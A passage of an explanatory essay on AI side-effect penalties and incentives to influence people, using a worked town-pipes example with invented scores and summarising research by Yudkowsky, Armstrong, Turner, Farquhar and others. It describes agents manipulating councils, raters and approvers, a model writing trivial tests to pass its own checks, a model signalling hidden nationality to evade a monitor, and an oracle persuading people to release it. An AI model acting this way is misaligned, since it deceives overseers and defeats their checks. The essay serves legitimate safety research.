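Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the 2016 suggestion, explains on Arbital why exempting follow-on effects allows too much. He returns to the AI that has to paint all cars pink. With the exemption, the AI no longer has that reason to stop people noticing the colour. But it could also use paint made of self-replicating machines, which keep replicating after the cars are pink. Both effects follow from the finished task, so the rule exempts both. In the town, the equivalent might be a cheap sealant that closes every leak and then slowly poisons the water.

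People can easily tell these effects apart because they are happy with one and not the other, but a rule that relied on this would have to judge which effects are good. Yudkowsky points out that the penalty was attractive because "low impact" seemed simpler to define than "low badness", and that such a rule would lose this advantage.

Arbital lists cases that a satisfactory rule would have to sort correctly. The rule should not penalize an AI when car owners gasp at a coat of ordinary pink paint, but it should penalize the AI if a nuclear plant it has shut down releases radioactivity. Yudkowsky thinks it would be difficult, but perhaps not impossible, to get these cases right with a general measure of impact and no further value judgements.

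### What most ways of doing the task would lead to

Yudkowsky tentatively proposes to fix this by looking at how common a consequence is among the different ways of completing the task. Most ways of painting cars pink lead people to notice, while very few lead to runaway replication. The rule would exempt the usual consequences and penalize the unusual ones.

In the town example, this can be a penalty on the distance between the actual human reaction $h$ and the reaction $e$ that the designer expects from a normal, competent answer. With task reward $r$ and direct footprint $f$, the score is

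$$r - \lambda\,\big(f + |h - e|\big).$$

| Output (invented figures, λ = 0.5) | Human reaction | Score if the designer expects 20 | Score if the designer expects 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank output | 0 | −10 | −1.5 |
| Full answer | 20 | 9.5 | 1 |
| Weak answer | 3 | −5 | 3.5 |
| Discouraging answer | 1 | 0 | 8.5 |
| Rebuilding answer | 100 | −25.5 | −34 |

If the designer expects a reaction of 20, the full answer scores highest by a wide margin, because the agent loses reward for discouraging the town and loses even more for talking it into rebuilding. If the designer wrongly expects 3, the discouraging answer scores highest, with 8.5 points. The full answer scores only 1 because the town does more than the designer predicted.

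The estimate doesn't have to be exact. At λ = 0.5, the full answer scores highest for any expected reaction between 10.5 and 55. The discouraging answer scores highest below that range, and the rebuilding answer scores highest above it. The range is wide, but the designer has to know that the estimate falls inside it.

A figure of 3 could easily come from a reasonable-looking method. To say what "most" answers lead to, the designer has to decide which answers to include and how much weight to give each. If the designer averages over consultants' reports for other towns, most of which covered only visible leaks or were never acted on, the expected reaction will be low. Averaging over excellent reports would give a higher figure, but someone first has to decide which reports were excellent. Yudkowsky himself asks what measure over the ways of completing a task would give the right result, and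 whether it would cause further problems.

He also doubts that the usual consequence is always the right target. An AI that shuts down a nuclear plant should try to prevent any release of radioactivity, not aim for a typical release. Likewise, if the agent mending pipes finds a way to fix all the leaks with half the digging, the reaction is 10 instead of 20, and its score falls from 9.5 to 4.5 because it caused less disruption than expected.

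The rule can also penalize an agent for honestly reporting a surprising result. If the agent finds twice as many leaks as anyone suspected, and its full answer leads to 40 units of work, it scores −0.5. An answer that left out half the leaks, and so led to the expected 20 units, would score higher unless the grader took off at least 10 points for the omission.

The designer could penalize only reactions larger than expected. The less disruptive repairs and the full answer would then both score 9.5, while rebuilding would stay at −25.5. But the discouraging answer would also score 9.5, because the agent would no longer lose points when the town did too little.

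Penalizing shortfalls also gives an agent that has found nothing useful a reason to answer anyway, because it loses 10 points for a blank page and only 5 for a weak answer. It gains 9.5 points if it can press a reluctant council into making the repairs. To use the two-sided rule well, someone has to know how much this town ought to do after a good answer, without yet knowing what a good answer would contain.

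### Permitting a message or a result

Armstrong and Levinstein argue that designers often have a much clearer idea of the benefit they want than of the harms they want to avoid. They therefore look for ways to permit that benefit specifically. The simplest is their comparison of worlds that contain the same message, $O$. Let $X$ mean that the AI is on and $\neg X$ that it is off, and let $V_w$ be the values of the variables that describe world $w$. The penalty is

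$$R = \max_w \big|P(V_w \mid X, O) - P(V_w \mid \neg X, O)\big|.$$

Both terms are conditional on $O$, so the penalty covers only the AI's influence by other routes. Armstrong and Levinstein call this an "unsafe output channel". In the town, the rebuilding answer would again score best, as it does whenever the penalty exempts human reactions.

Another version permits a result instead of a message. Suppose the owners of an AI want stock-market advice, and will announce that the AI's advice was good if their fortune has grown tenfold after a year. This announcement, $A$, replaces $O$ in the formula. The penalty then compares worlds in which the AI gave advice and the owners got rich with worlds in which the AI was off, the message came from somewhere else, and the owners got rich anyway. The other source could be a person, a chatbot or a random selection.

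Armstrong and Levinstein want success without the AI to be reasonably likely, so that the comparison world is not strange. For example, the AI might recommend one stock out of a thousand, with a stock chosen at random if the AI is off. If $A$ is the announcement that the chosen stock beat all the others, its probability without the AI is 1 in 1,000. They describe the AI as a "probability pump" because it raises the chance of something people might have achieved without it. The penalty uses the announcement because it is easier to define than getting rich, but they warn that telling the AI to make the announcement happen would be very dangerous.

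For the town, $A$ could be an announcement that leakage has halved. This suggests an answer to Yudkowsky's question about measure, because it weights each way of halving the leakage by how likely it would have been without the agent. But the most likely way may not be the best. A town that doesn't know where its hidden leaks are might have to replace long stretches of pipe. If that made the expected reaction 60, the distance rule would give −10.5 to the full answer and −5.5 to the rebuilding answer.

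The formula also compares only worlds in which the announcement occurs. When the town reads a discouraging answer and does nothing, nobody announces anything, so the comparison gives the agent no reason to avoid that outcome.

One of Armstrong and Levinstein's schemes uses two AIs, Alice and Bob, to aim a laser at an approaching asteroid. Alice works out one coordinate and Bob the other. Each AI's objective counts only worlds in which the other is off, where its own coordinate is useless and so has little impact. Both therefore give correct coordinates, and the laser deflects the asteroid. Each AI still has a reason to avoid any harm it could do alone.

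In the town, one agent could name the streets with leaks and another could give the distance along each street. Neither would have a reason to discourage the crews, since each would assume that its half won't lead to any repairs. A frightening claim about next year's repair bill could influence the council even without the other half, so the penalty would count that influence. But most advice can't be divided into halves that are useless alone. The scheme also breaks down if the agents can see that both are running, and Armstrong and Levinstein expect the agents' behaviour to become undefined in that case.

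### Asking people what to permit

Schimpf and Fluri argued in 2022 that a side-effect penalty must not prevent every large effect. They assume that people will want to use an advanced AI whose goals match their own, and that it may need to stop others from building a dangerous one. Their deliberately simplified example is an AI that melts all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI systems. They acknowledge that their argument is weaker if humanity finds another safeguard or stops developing such systems. The town needs a large effect for a much more ordinary reason, because mending its pipes is itself a large effect.

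One analysis, based on argument rather than experiment, concluded that relative reachability, attainable utility and a related method cannot tell good large effects from bad ones. On this view, these penalties block all large effects except those the designer exempts, for example by rewarding them directly, and nobody could feasibly specify every exemption.

For a narrow task, a list of permitted consequences might still be manageable. Arbital suggests that after a cancer cure, operators might need to permit only a few consequences, such as people feeling healthier. The agent could then keep its other effects small. The waterworks might permit repairs to leaking pipes, the spending on them, and public discussion of both. If these exemptions cover the full answer's 20 units and the same amount of work within a rebuild, the full answer scores 9.5 and rebuilding scores −25.5. The discouraging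 answer ties with the full one, as it does when the designer penalizes only excess.

People could also build the list by answering questions. Lindner and colleagues describe a system by Zhang, Durfee and Singh that asks a human overseer which features of the environment it may change, choosing the most informative questions.

But the agent then has a reason to influence whoever controls the list. If it gets "replacement of ageing pipes" added, the rebuilding answer's score could rise from −25.5 to 14.5, which is 5 points more than the full answer's. Arbital warns that the designer would somehow have to keep the agent from preferring that its programmers permit more. The agent should also not seek out consequences that they are likely to permit by mistake, which it could do without persuading anyone, for example by noticing that the wording on pipes is vague.

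A designer who can't write the list in advance could have the agent report its largest expected effects and wait for approval. Arbital proposes this as a use for an impact measure even if separating good effects from bad ones turns out to require values. The measure would only have to ensure that no large effect stayed hidden from the operators. Lindner and colleagues similarly suggest using a high penalty as a signal for the designer to give feedback, instead of automatically reducing the agent's reward. They think this could help when the task reward and the penalty conflict, as the two do for the full answer.

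Schimpf and Fluri point out that people approving a drastic action would need to understand both its implications and the consequences of the alternative, such as doing nothing. The agent may be the operators' main source of information on both. Suppose approval removes the penalty for human reactions and refusal leaves all of it in place. Approval is then worth 10 points to an agent that proposes the full answer and 50 to one that proposes rebuilding. The agent would therefore have the strongest reason to make its report sound reassuring when it proposes the largest projects. It would also have to persuade only one official at the waterworks, instead of the whole council.

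If the operators sorted reports by size of effect, they would overlook the discouraging answer, because it leaves the town almost the same as a blank page would. To catch it, they would have to ask what a clearer answer would have led to.

The baseline could also be what people expect the agent to do. This matches everyday ideas of impact better than an inaction baseline does. For example, if the baseline were all the other drivers staying home, ordinary traffic would count as a large impact on anyone using the road. Compared with what people expect, ordinary traffic hardly counts, while a car on the wrong side of the road counts heavily.

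But expectations are hard to measure. People may be unsure what they expected, or decide after a surprise that they should have expected it. The agent can also change their expectations. If it spends months telling the council that modern towns replace their whole networks, and the expected reaction rises above 55, the rebuilding answer becomes the best one. If it instead says that reports like this rarely lead to anything, and the expected reaction falls below 10.5, the discouraging answer becomes the best one.

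The designer could record everyone's expectations before the agent says anything. That would work for the first report, but an agent that advises the town every year helps shape what people expect from the next report. After several discouraging reports, people would expect another.

### Whether a penalty can do without values

All these variants bring human judgement back into a penalty that was supposed to need little of it. One critic of Turner's work argued that this is hard to avoid, because a penalty can't easily be safe, useful and free of human values at the same time. It is easy to make a penalty safe and free of human values if it doesn't also have to be useful. For example, if an agent earns at most 1 point for a task and any action loses it 2, it will always do nothing. This rule requires no knowledge of human values and prevents the agent from causing a catastrophe by acting,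 but nobody would build such an agent.

To show why values matter, the critic imagined that people cared enormously about being better than machines at games. AlphaGo, the program that beat leading human players at Go, would then have been a catastrophe. A penalty that ignored values would have to treat AlphaGo the same way whether or not people cared about this.

Turner replied that an agent can beat people at a game while leaving them able to beat it later, for example by switching it off. He argued that real catastrophes destroy people's ability to achieve many different goals, whereas more benign changes do not. His attainable-utility penalty has worked if people can recover from whatever the agent does. He had not yet seen a terrible outcome with a low objective impact, and said that nobody had found a goal that an agent with the penalty couldn't pursue in a low-impact way. The penalty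 ruled out only certain methods of pursuing a goal.

Others in the discussion were not convinced. One raised the possibility of extreme suffering, which nobody can undo. Another asked what low impact would mean for an AI that helps people manage a complicated, fast-changing world, since the intended help might change that world as much as a disaster would.

Turner's reply is stronger for catastrophes than for permitted consequences. Asking whether people can recover helps to distinguish repairs from a ruinous rebuilding project. But the town can't get back the money it spends on good repairs either, and it could recover from a discouraging answer by rereading the report more carefully. By this test, the full answer would still look worse than the discouraging one, even though the town wants the repairs.

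Lindner and colleagues show how a penalty that ignores values can go wrong even without human reactions. In their example, an AI runs a chemical plant and loses reward in proportion to the mass of waste it releases. Some of the reactions it can choose produce harmless waste, such as oxygen, and others produce toxic waste. If the reaction with the least waste is also the most toxic, the penalty favours it. Whatever the value of λ, the plant either stands idle or may release poison. Such a penalty would also discourage welcome surprises, such as a cheap way for the plant to remove carbon dioxide from the air.

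Naiff and Goel agree that a measure of impact has to depend on what people care about. They cite Armstrong's argument about an AI whose actions slightly unbalance the Earth, so that the planets' orbits shift noticeably over a billion years. Killing everyone on Earth would be trivial by comparison if impact were measured by the mass displaced.

But they think an AI could learn what people regard as impactful more easily than it could learn everything they value. People with opposite values often agree that something is a large change. They write that Gandhi and Hitler would agree that invading Poland was impactful, but not about whether it was good. Where people disagree about impact, the designer could use the highest estimate, and overestimates would mostly make the agent too cautious.

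This makes size easier to measure, but it doesn't settle which large effects to permit. Two councillors can agree that rebuilding the network would be an enormous change even if only one of them wants it. Using the highest estimate would also let the resident most upset by roadworks set the penalty for useful repairs.

Naiff and Goel suggest training a model on human ratings of impact, but warn that an agent might learn to manipulate this check or exploit its mistakes. At λ = 0.5, an agent gains half a point for each unit of impact the raters miss. An agent that aimed to get the town to rebuild its network could gain 40 points by making 100 units of work look like 20.

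## Removing the agent's reward for influencing people

All the rules so far change the penalty. A designer can also change the reward, so that the agent earns nothing from what people do with its output. For example, if the agent no longer earns 5 points when the town goes ahead with rebuilding, it has no reason to push for it, and the designer doesn't need a penalty to outweigh those points.

### Fixing the town's response

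Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, give a general method for this. They start with a causal graph, in which arrows run from each thing to whatever it affects. In the town, the agent's output affects its reward along two paths:

$$\text{output} \to \text{grade for the text} \to \text{reward}$$

$$\text{output} \to \text{town's reaction} \to \text{outcome} \to \text{reward}$$

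As long as the lower path exists, the agent can have an incentive to control the town's reaction. The designer cuts it by calculating the reward as if the town had reacted to a reference output $\bar{o}$, whatever the agent actually wrote. In the earlier notation, where $W$ combines an output with the way people behave, the path-specific reward is

$$R_{\text{path}}(o) = R_{\text{spec}}\big(W(o,\, h(\bar{o}))\big).$$

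When the side-effect penalty exempts human reactions, an agent that loses points whenever the town fails to act has a reason to raise $p$, the probability that the town acts. The path-specific reward replaces $p$ with the probability that the town would act on the reference output. That probability is the same whatever the agent writes, so the agent can't increase its reward by pressing the council. It still gets credit for anything its output achieves by other routes.

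Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to set the reference reaction. The most principled is to simulate how people would respond to a policy the designer trusts, such as that of an adviser who sends plain reports. A designer who can't simulate that can use a rule for how people's behaviour tends to develop, or assume that it will stay as it is now. The reference must not depend on the agent's own action, even indirectly, or the agent will again have an incentive to influence people.

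In one example of the method, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point and a short one earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the water and collects 10 points. The path-specific agent calculates its reward as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path for 1 point.

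If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path. An agent with a 10% chance of acting at random at each step sometimes pushes the person by accident and then takes the short path, which raises its average reward to 1.43. Similarly, an adviser with this objective would not try to talk the town into rebuilding, but would adapt its advice if the town rebuilt anyway.

### Delicate states

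The method is meant for what Farquhar and colleagues call delicate state, a part of the world that is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate action. People's political beliefs are one example. Specifying which beliefs a recommender system should encourage may be unethical, so Farquhar and colleagues would rather give the system no incentive to change beliefs at all.

The town's decision fits this description. The rule based on an expected reaction required somebody to know how much the town ought to do. The path-specific reward requires only a reference reaction that the agent can't affect, which is much easier to provide because a poor guess doesn't give the agent a reason to steer the town towards it.

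But removing the incentive makes an agent safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to a puzzle box that opens easily if someone presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already face influences from many directions. A council might be stable too if it has its own engineers and a vocal opposition, but probably not if it gets all its technical advice from one agent.

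### Effects the agent doesn't seek

In the town example, the designer can apply the method to the task reward alone or to the whole score, including the penalty. With a blank page as the reference output, the rebuilding answer loses its 5 extra points either way. If the designer applies the method to the whole score, the penalty no longer counts people's reactions to the output.

| Output (invented figures, λ = 0.5) | Task reward without the part earned through people | Score with reactions exempt | Score with every reaction counted |
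|---|---|---|---|
| Blank output | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full answer | 10 | 9.5 | −0.5 |
| Weak answer | 4 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Discouraging answer | 10 | 9.5 | 9 |
| Rebuilding answer | 10 | 9.5 | −40.5 |

When the penalty exempts people's reactions, the full, discouraging and rebuilding answers all score 9.5. The agent no longer seeks the large effect, but it has no reason to avoid it, so something trivial could break the tie. If the person grading the text gives bold plans an extra tenth of a point, the rebuilding answer scores 9.6, and the town may dig up its whole network.

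When the penalty counts every reaction, the discouraging answer again scores best, with 9 points. Changing the reward doesn't remove the incentive created by the penalty, and now nothing in the reward offsets it.

Farquhar and colleagues state that an agent with no incentive to influence people may still influence them systematically while pursuing something else. They saw this in a simulated recommender system with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users grew more interested in the topics they saw, and those who got good recommendations came back more often. The designers treated preferences as delicate but left the system free to earn users' loyalty.

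All three ways of setting the reference slowed the drift in preferences over 2,000 training steps, with little loss of accuracy. Preferences still drifted, because accurate recommendations show people more of what they already like. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift. The town faces the same problem if the most informative report is also the most alarming.

The calculation is also hard to check. Except for effects within one time step, experiments alone can't identify the path-specific effect, because nobody can observe a town that receives one report but reacts to another. The designer needs a simulation or further assumptions, as well as a causal graph that divides the world up correctly. For a single report, a simple substitute is to grade the text and never award the 5 points.

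### When influence is the only way to earn anything

That substitute works because the text has its own grade. In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) tested path-specific objectives without such a grade, in two small games between a signaller, which has information, and a target, which sees only the signal.

In the war game, the signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It gets 2 points if the target doesn't attack and 1 point for the action that suits its type, which is defending if strong and retreating if weak. An ordinary signaller always defends, so the target mistakes a weak one for a strong one and doesn't attack. Removing the path through the target's decision leaves only the 1 point for the suitable action to influence the signaller's choice, so a weak signaller honestly retreats.

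In the other game, the signaller sees a number from 0 to 2 and the target bets on what it is. The signaller earns points only through the target's bet. Usually it earns more if the target is right, but one time in ten it can earn more if the target is wrong. Removing the path through the target's bet makes good and bad signals earn the same reward, so the signaller learns nothing. Sahbane and colleagues note that the method stops an agent from learning to persuade, teach or coordinate with people, as well as to deceive them.

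An agent rewarded only for mended leaks would be in the same position. Its reward would reflect the reference reaction whatever it wrote, so the full answer's direct footprint would make it score half a point less than the blank page.

Sahbane and colleagues got better results from shielding, in which a check during training rejects any policy that deceives the target and keeps the best one that doesn't. The shielded agent learned to report honestly in both games. The check tests whether the target has a false belief that the signaller doesn't share, and whether the signaller intends to cause the target's decision. It would catch an exaggerated repair bill, but a discouraging answer made of true statements might pass. It also tries every possible situation, which is feasible in a game with only a few situations but not in a town.

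### Grading answers that nobody reads

Another way to keep people's reactions out of the reward is to grade the agent only when nobody has seen its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose this for an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. They assume, as a worst case, that at least one possible answer would persuade people to release the oracle from confinement.

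Once the oracle has answered, a random device occasionally hides the answer from everyone, which they call an erasure. An automated system then waits to see what happens and scores the hidden answer. If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero before anyone reads what it wrote. Its reward is

$$R = I_E \cdot S(F, o),$$

where $I_E$ is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise, $F$ is the quantity in question and $o$ is the answer. $S$ is a proper scoring rule, meaning one that gives the highest expected score to an honest estimate, such as $-(F-o)^2$. The oracle does best by answering $\mathbb{E}(F \mid E)$, the value it expects if nobody reads the answer. Manipulating readers gains nothing, because in every episode with a reader the reward is zero. The argument does require that the oracle can't manipulate the automated scorer.

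Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, each company earned a fixed amount. If people saw it, the company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the predicted profit. For example, a company that would have earned 6 with the prediction hidden earned 7.8 when people saw a prediction of 6. The network's error on hidden predictions fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published predictions would have done best to predict 10.5 for that company, because publishing that figure would cause the company to earn 10.5.

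The design suits questions whose useful answer doesn't depend on anyone reading it. The town could ask whether there is a leak under a particular street, as long as crews will open the street on a fixed date anyway. It could also ask how much water it will lose next year. The oracle would predict how much the town would lose if nobody acted on the warning, which is what the council needs to know. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes the same point about forecasts of risk, which people want so that they can prevent the predicted harm.

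This approach fails when the answer is valuable because people use it. If the town asked the oracle for the repair plan that would save the most water, nobody would carry out the plan in the episodes that count, so the scorer could never compare the plan with its results. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work, which produces useful information only if someone tests the treatment after an erasure. The town could arrange such a test for a plan that an engineer has already written, by promising to carry it out whenever the oracle's forecast is hidden. But the town would then sometimes have to carry out a bad plan, and it couldn't test a plan that only the oracle has seen.

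The town must also avoid asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure. Otherwise the first oracle would predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. A second system created the same problem for the inaction baseline, but here the designer can forbid asking a second oracle. *Counterfactual Planning* avoids real erasures by having them occur only in the model that the oracle uses to choose its answer, so people can always read the answer.

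A designer who combines the oracle with a side-effect penalty has to limit both to the hidden episodes. Suppose an automated grader marks the text as usual, but only for the one answer in ten that nobody reads, while the penalty applies to every answer and counts people's reactions. The full answer's expected score is $1 - 0.5 \times (1 + 0.9 \times 20) = -8.5$, the discouraging answer scores 0.05 and a blank page scores 0. If the penalty also applies only to hidden answers, the full, discouraging and rebuilding answers tie again, at 0.95.

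### Predictors that people are supposed to act on

Later work on AI predictors has tried to remove the reward for influence without hiding any answers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) explains the concern that an AI rewarded for long-run accuracy might do well by making the world more predictable. Such an AI would need no goal for people beyond having them behave as it forecast.

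*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) addresses this through the training data. What happens after people read an answer doesn't feed back into the training run that produced the predictor. It may enter a later dataset, but only as an ordinary observation, so training never favours a predictor for the effects of its own answers. The predictor can still forecast those effects. In the town, the agent could estimate how the council will respond to its report, even though training never rewarded it for a particular response.

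A council could also ask for one forecast of what happens if it mends the leaks and another of what happens if it rebuilds. Each forecast takes the council's decision as given, so it can't come true merely by changing that decision. But *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) warns that a predictor can still influence the choice by misreporting some of the forecasts. For example, if rebuilding is easier to predict, the predictor may make repairs look worse than they are. The paper proposes a zero-sum competition between predictors as a remedy. A predictor then gains nothing by steering the council towards an easily predicted choice, since its rival should predict that choice equally well.

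*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) goes further and accepts that an oracle influences people, since they consult it because they want its answer to affect what they do. The problem arises when several answers would each come true if reported and the oracle can pick whichever suits it. The proposed design therefore reports a set of answers and gives the oracle no choice among them. This is closer to the town's situation than a rule that nobody may read the report, but it deals only with forecasts, and advice about what to do isn't true or false in the same way.

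### Approving the advice before anyone acts on it

None of these methods gives the agent a reason to prefer the full answer to the rebuilding answer. An engineer at the waterworks could, by reading both and judging which would serve the town better. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turn this kind of judgement into a training method. It trains the agent to maximize only the reward for its current step,

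$$r_{\text{MONA}}(s, a) = r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The actual later outcomes never enter the reward. The agent can still learn to make long-term plans, but only ones whose merits the overseer can see in advance.

The Google DeepMind researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on tasks where an early step could corrupt a later one. In one task, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests, which its bad code then passed. Across ten training runs, the model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better programs, as judged by separate high-quality tests.

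The loan experiment is closer to the town's discouraging answer. A model had to summarize a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary alone whether to lend. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through tone, describing a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and casting doubt on the same figures when the applicant was English. The model trained with MONA did not do this, and its decisions were about as good as they could be without knowing the applicant's nationality.

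Hidden signalling returned when the researchers based approval on outcomes. They had a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision from each summary, and used the result as the approval score. The summarizing model soon learned which tone would influence the frozen copy's decision. A designer would make the same mistake by showing reports to a simulated council and basing approval on the number of leaks mended, since the agent would learn whatever tone influences the council.

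The engineer's approval can break the tie between the three answers in the town example. Suppose the penalty exempts human reactions, so each answer starts at 9.5 points. Suppose also that approval adds 3 points to the full answer, adds nothing to the discouraging one and takes 2 from the rebuilding one (these adjustments are invented). The scores are then 12.5, 9.5 and 7.5, and the agent gives the full answer. If the penalty still counts every reaction, the agent will give the full answer only if the engineer prefers it to the discouraging one by more than 9.5 points.

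The agent now has a reason to influence the engineer. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues prove that their method removes the incentive to control later states and rewards, but not the incentive to control the approval of the current step. The agent would still be rewarded for exaggerating the repair bill if the engineer believed it. They say the method doesn't prevent flattery or other single-step tricks, and recommend keeping steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate. A ten-page report that could lead a town to rebuild its network is a very large step. The method protects the town better when the agent advises it every year, because the agent gains nothing from using this year's report to prepare the council for a bigger project later.

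Asking a better judge doesn't necessarily help. If the engineer relied on a prediction market, traders who expected a frightening report to get the leaks mended would forecast success, and the engineer would approve the report without knowing why they were so confident. Relying on approval also reduces performance, since an agent can't get approval for a brilliant plan that the overseer doesn't understand. For that reason, the researchers did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025 and presented it as preparation for much more capable ones.

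### Incentives to change what people want

Training an agent to look only one step ahead doesn't remove every incentive to influence people. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models people whose preferences change, partly because of the AI. In one example, a system can turn a user called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The system loses 100 points at first because Bob dislikes the influence, but it gains 100 from each later dose, so influencing him produces a net gain from the third step onwards. A shorter horizon removes that incentive. Clickbait, by contrast, earns reward immediately and loses the user's trust later, so a system that looks only one step ahead will choose it, while one that looks further ahead won't.

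"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight objectives an AI might have when people's preferences can change. One judges the AI's actions by the preferences people would have had if the AI had done nothing, and the paper groups path-specific objectives with it. This objective can still lead to unwanted influence. In the paper's example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. Judged by the preferences he would have without the AI, the AI should encourage him. Encouraging him changes his preferences, even though the AI gains nothing from the change itself. A council that has always wanted a new network could come to regret getting it in the same way.

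A stricter objective requires people's preferences to develop exactly as they would have without the AI. In most of the examples Carroll and colleagues consider, the AI can satisfy it only by doing nothing. Another objective permits influence if every version of the person, before and after the influence, would prefer the result to inaction. That would allow useful advice when all the versions agree, but when they disagree it may again leave only inaction. Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. They suggest aiming for acceptable compromises, like those people manage when they help each other.

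*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes one such compromise. It sets a budget $B$ for how far a system may shift a person's preferences in total and a cap $\delta_{\max}$ on the shift in any single step, both measured against a reference policy. If we limited work on the pipes in the same way, a limit of 50 units would rule out the rebuilding answer and leave the full and discouraging answers tied at 9.5. The agent would gain nothing by reducing a reaction that was already below the limit. But the designer would again have to predict what the town would have done without the report. The path-specific reward and the hidden answers had made that prediction unnecessary for a simple written answer.

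## Charging the agent for part of what people do

A designer can count part of a human reaction instead of all or none of it. One way is to work out how much of the reaction the agent caused and penalize the agent for that share. Another is to count only the actions people didn't choose freely.

### Effects that travel through other agents

To calculate a share, the designer first has to separate the effects that go through people from the rest. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) defines a quantity for this. In the paper's main example, an AI recommends treatments for a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and a clinician can override it. Suppose the patient dies but would have survived if the AI had made a different recommendation. The alternative may have been a better treatment, or it may only have prompted the clinician to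 override the AI and choose something else.

The definition uses three worlds. In the first, the AI takes the action under study, $a$. In the second, it takes a reference action, $a^*$. In the third, the AI takes $a^*$, but a chosen group of agents $N$ behaves as it would have in the first world, while all other agents behave as in the second. The agent-specific effect is the difference that this makes to the probability of an outcome $y$:

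$$\text{ASE}^{N}_{a,a^*}(y) = P_{\text{third}}(y) - P_{\text{second}}(y)$$

In the town, $a$ is the report, $a^*$ is a blank page and $N$ is everyone who might react. The third world is then $W(\varnothing, h(o))$, where nobody has written a report but people act as if they had read it. If $W$ stands for a single quantity, such as the amount of work on the network, the total change splits in two:

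$$W(o,h(o)) - W(\varnothing,h(\varnothing)) = \underbrace{W(\varnothing,h(o)) - W(\varnothing,h(\varnothing))}_{\text{through people}} + \underbrace{W(o,h(o)) - W(\varnothing,h(o))}_{\text{direct}}$$

For the full answer, this is 21 = 20 + 1. A penalty that exempts human reactions keeps only the direct part.

To estimate the effect, Triantafyllou and colleagues use a causal model in which each event depends on earlier events and random noise. They start from a recorded failure and sample noise that fits the record. They replay the case with the alternative action and note how the clinician responds. Then they replay it with the original action, but make the clinician respond as in the first replay. They average the results of this second replay over 100 samples and subtract what actually happened to get the effect that went through the clinician.

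The record alone isn't enough to determine what would have happened, because several causal models may fit it and imply different outcomes. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore assume that each variable's possible values have a known order, and that a larger noise term never moves the variable down that order. In a test with six simulated agents, small errors about the agents' behaviour had little effect on the estimates, but assuming the wrong order could distort them badly.

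The sepsis simulation covered thousands of alternative actions that would probably have saved a patient who died. The clinician's trust in the AI ranged from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Even at 0.6, close to 40% of the AI's alternative actions worked mostly through the clinician's response. At 1, when the clinician never overrides the AI, the effect through the clinician fell to zero.

In the simulation, the AI's treatment goes ahead unless the clinician intervenes, so a clinician who never intervenes contributes nothing and the whole effect is attributed to the AI. A side-effect penalty that divided effects this way would treat the same rebuild differently depending on how the council approved it. If the town's agent could start work unless the council objected, and the council never objected, all 101 units of the rebuild would count as direct. If the council had to sign each plan, the rebuild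 would go through people, even if the members signed without reading. The designer would need to decide whether an unread signature counts as a human decision.

### Dividing an effect between the agent and the town

Knowing that 20 units went through people doesn't settle how many of them the agent should answer for. Turner guessed that the Shapley value might help. It gives each player its average contribution over all the orders in which the players could join. With $v(S)$ as the effect that a group $S$ would have without the others, player $i$ out of $n$ receives

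$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

Here $N$ is the set of all players. If an effect of 100 needs both the agent and a person, each adds nothing when joining first and 100 when joining second, so each bears 50. If the person alone would have caused 60, the agent adds nothing when it joins first and 40 when it joins second, so it bears 20 and the person bears 80.

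In the first case, a comparison with inaction would attribute all 100 units to the agent. The same comparison would also attribute all 100 to the person, making a total of 200 for an effect of 100. Shapley shares avoid this double counting because they always add up to the total effect.

Partial charges also help when the effect would have happened anyway. If a second system would otherwise have talked the town into rebuilding, the first agent scores 14.5 for doing the same when its action is compared with inaction. The Shapley value assigns two thirds of the 100 units to the town, because nobody can rebuild without it, and a sixth to each system. The first agent is then charged for about 16.7 units and scores about 6.2.

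*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) combines Shapley shares with agent-specific effects. In one simulated sepsis case, a clinician could have raised the patient's chance of successful treatment from zero to 82% by overriding the AI at step 10. About 46% of this gain would have come from how the AI and the clinician acted afterwards, and the rest from the change in the patient's condition. The paper suggests that a clinician who couldn't have foreseen the AI's later responses might bear 73.5% of the blame.

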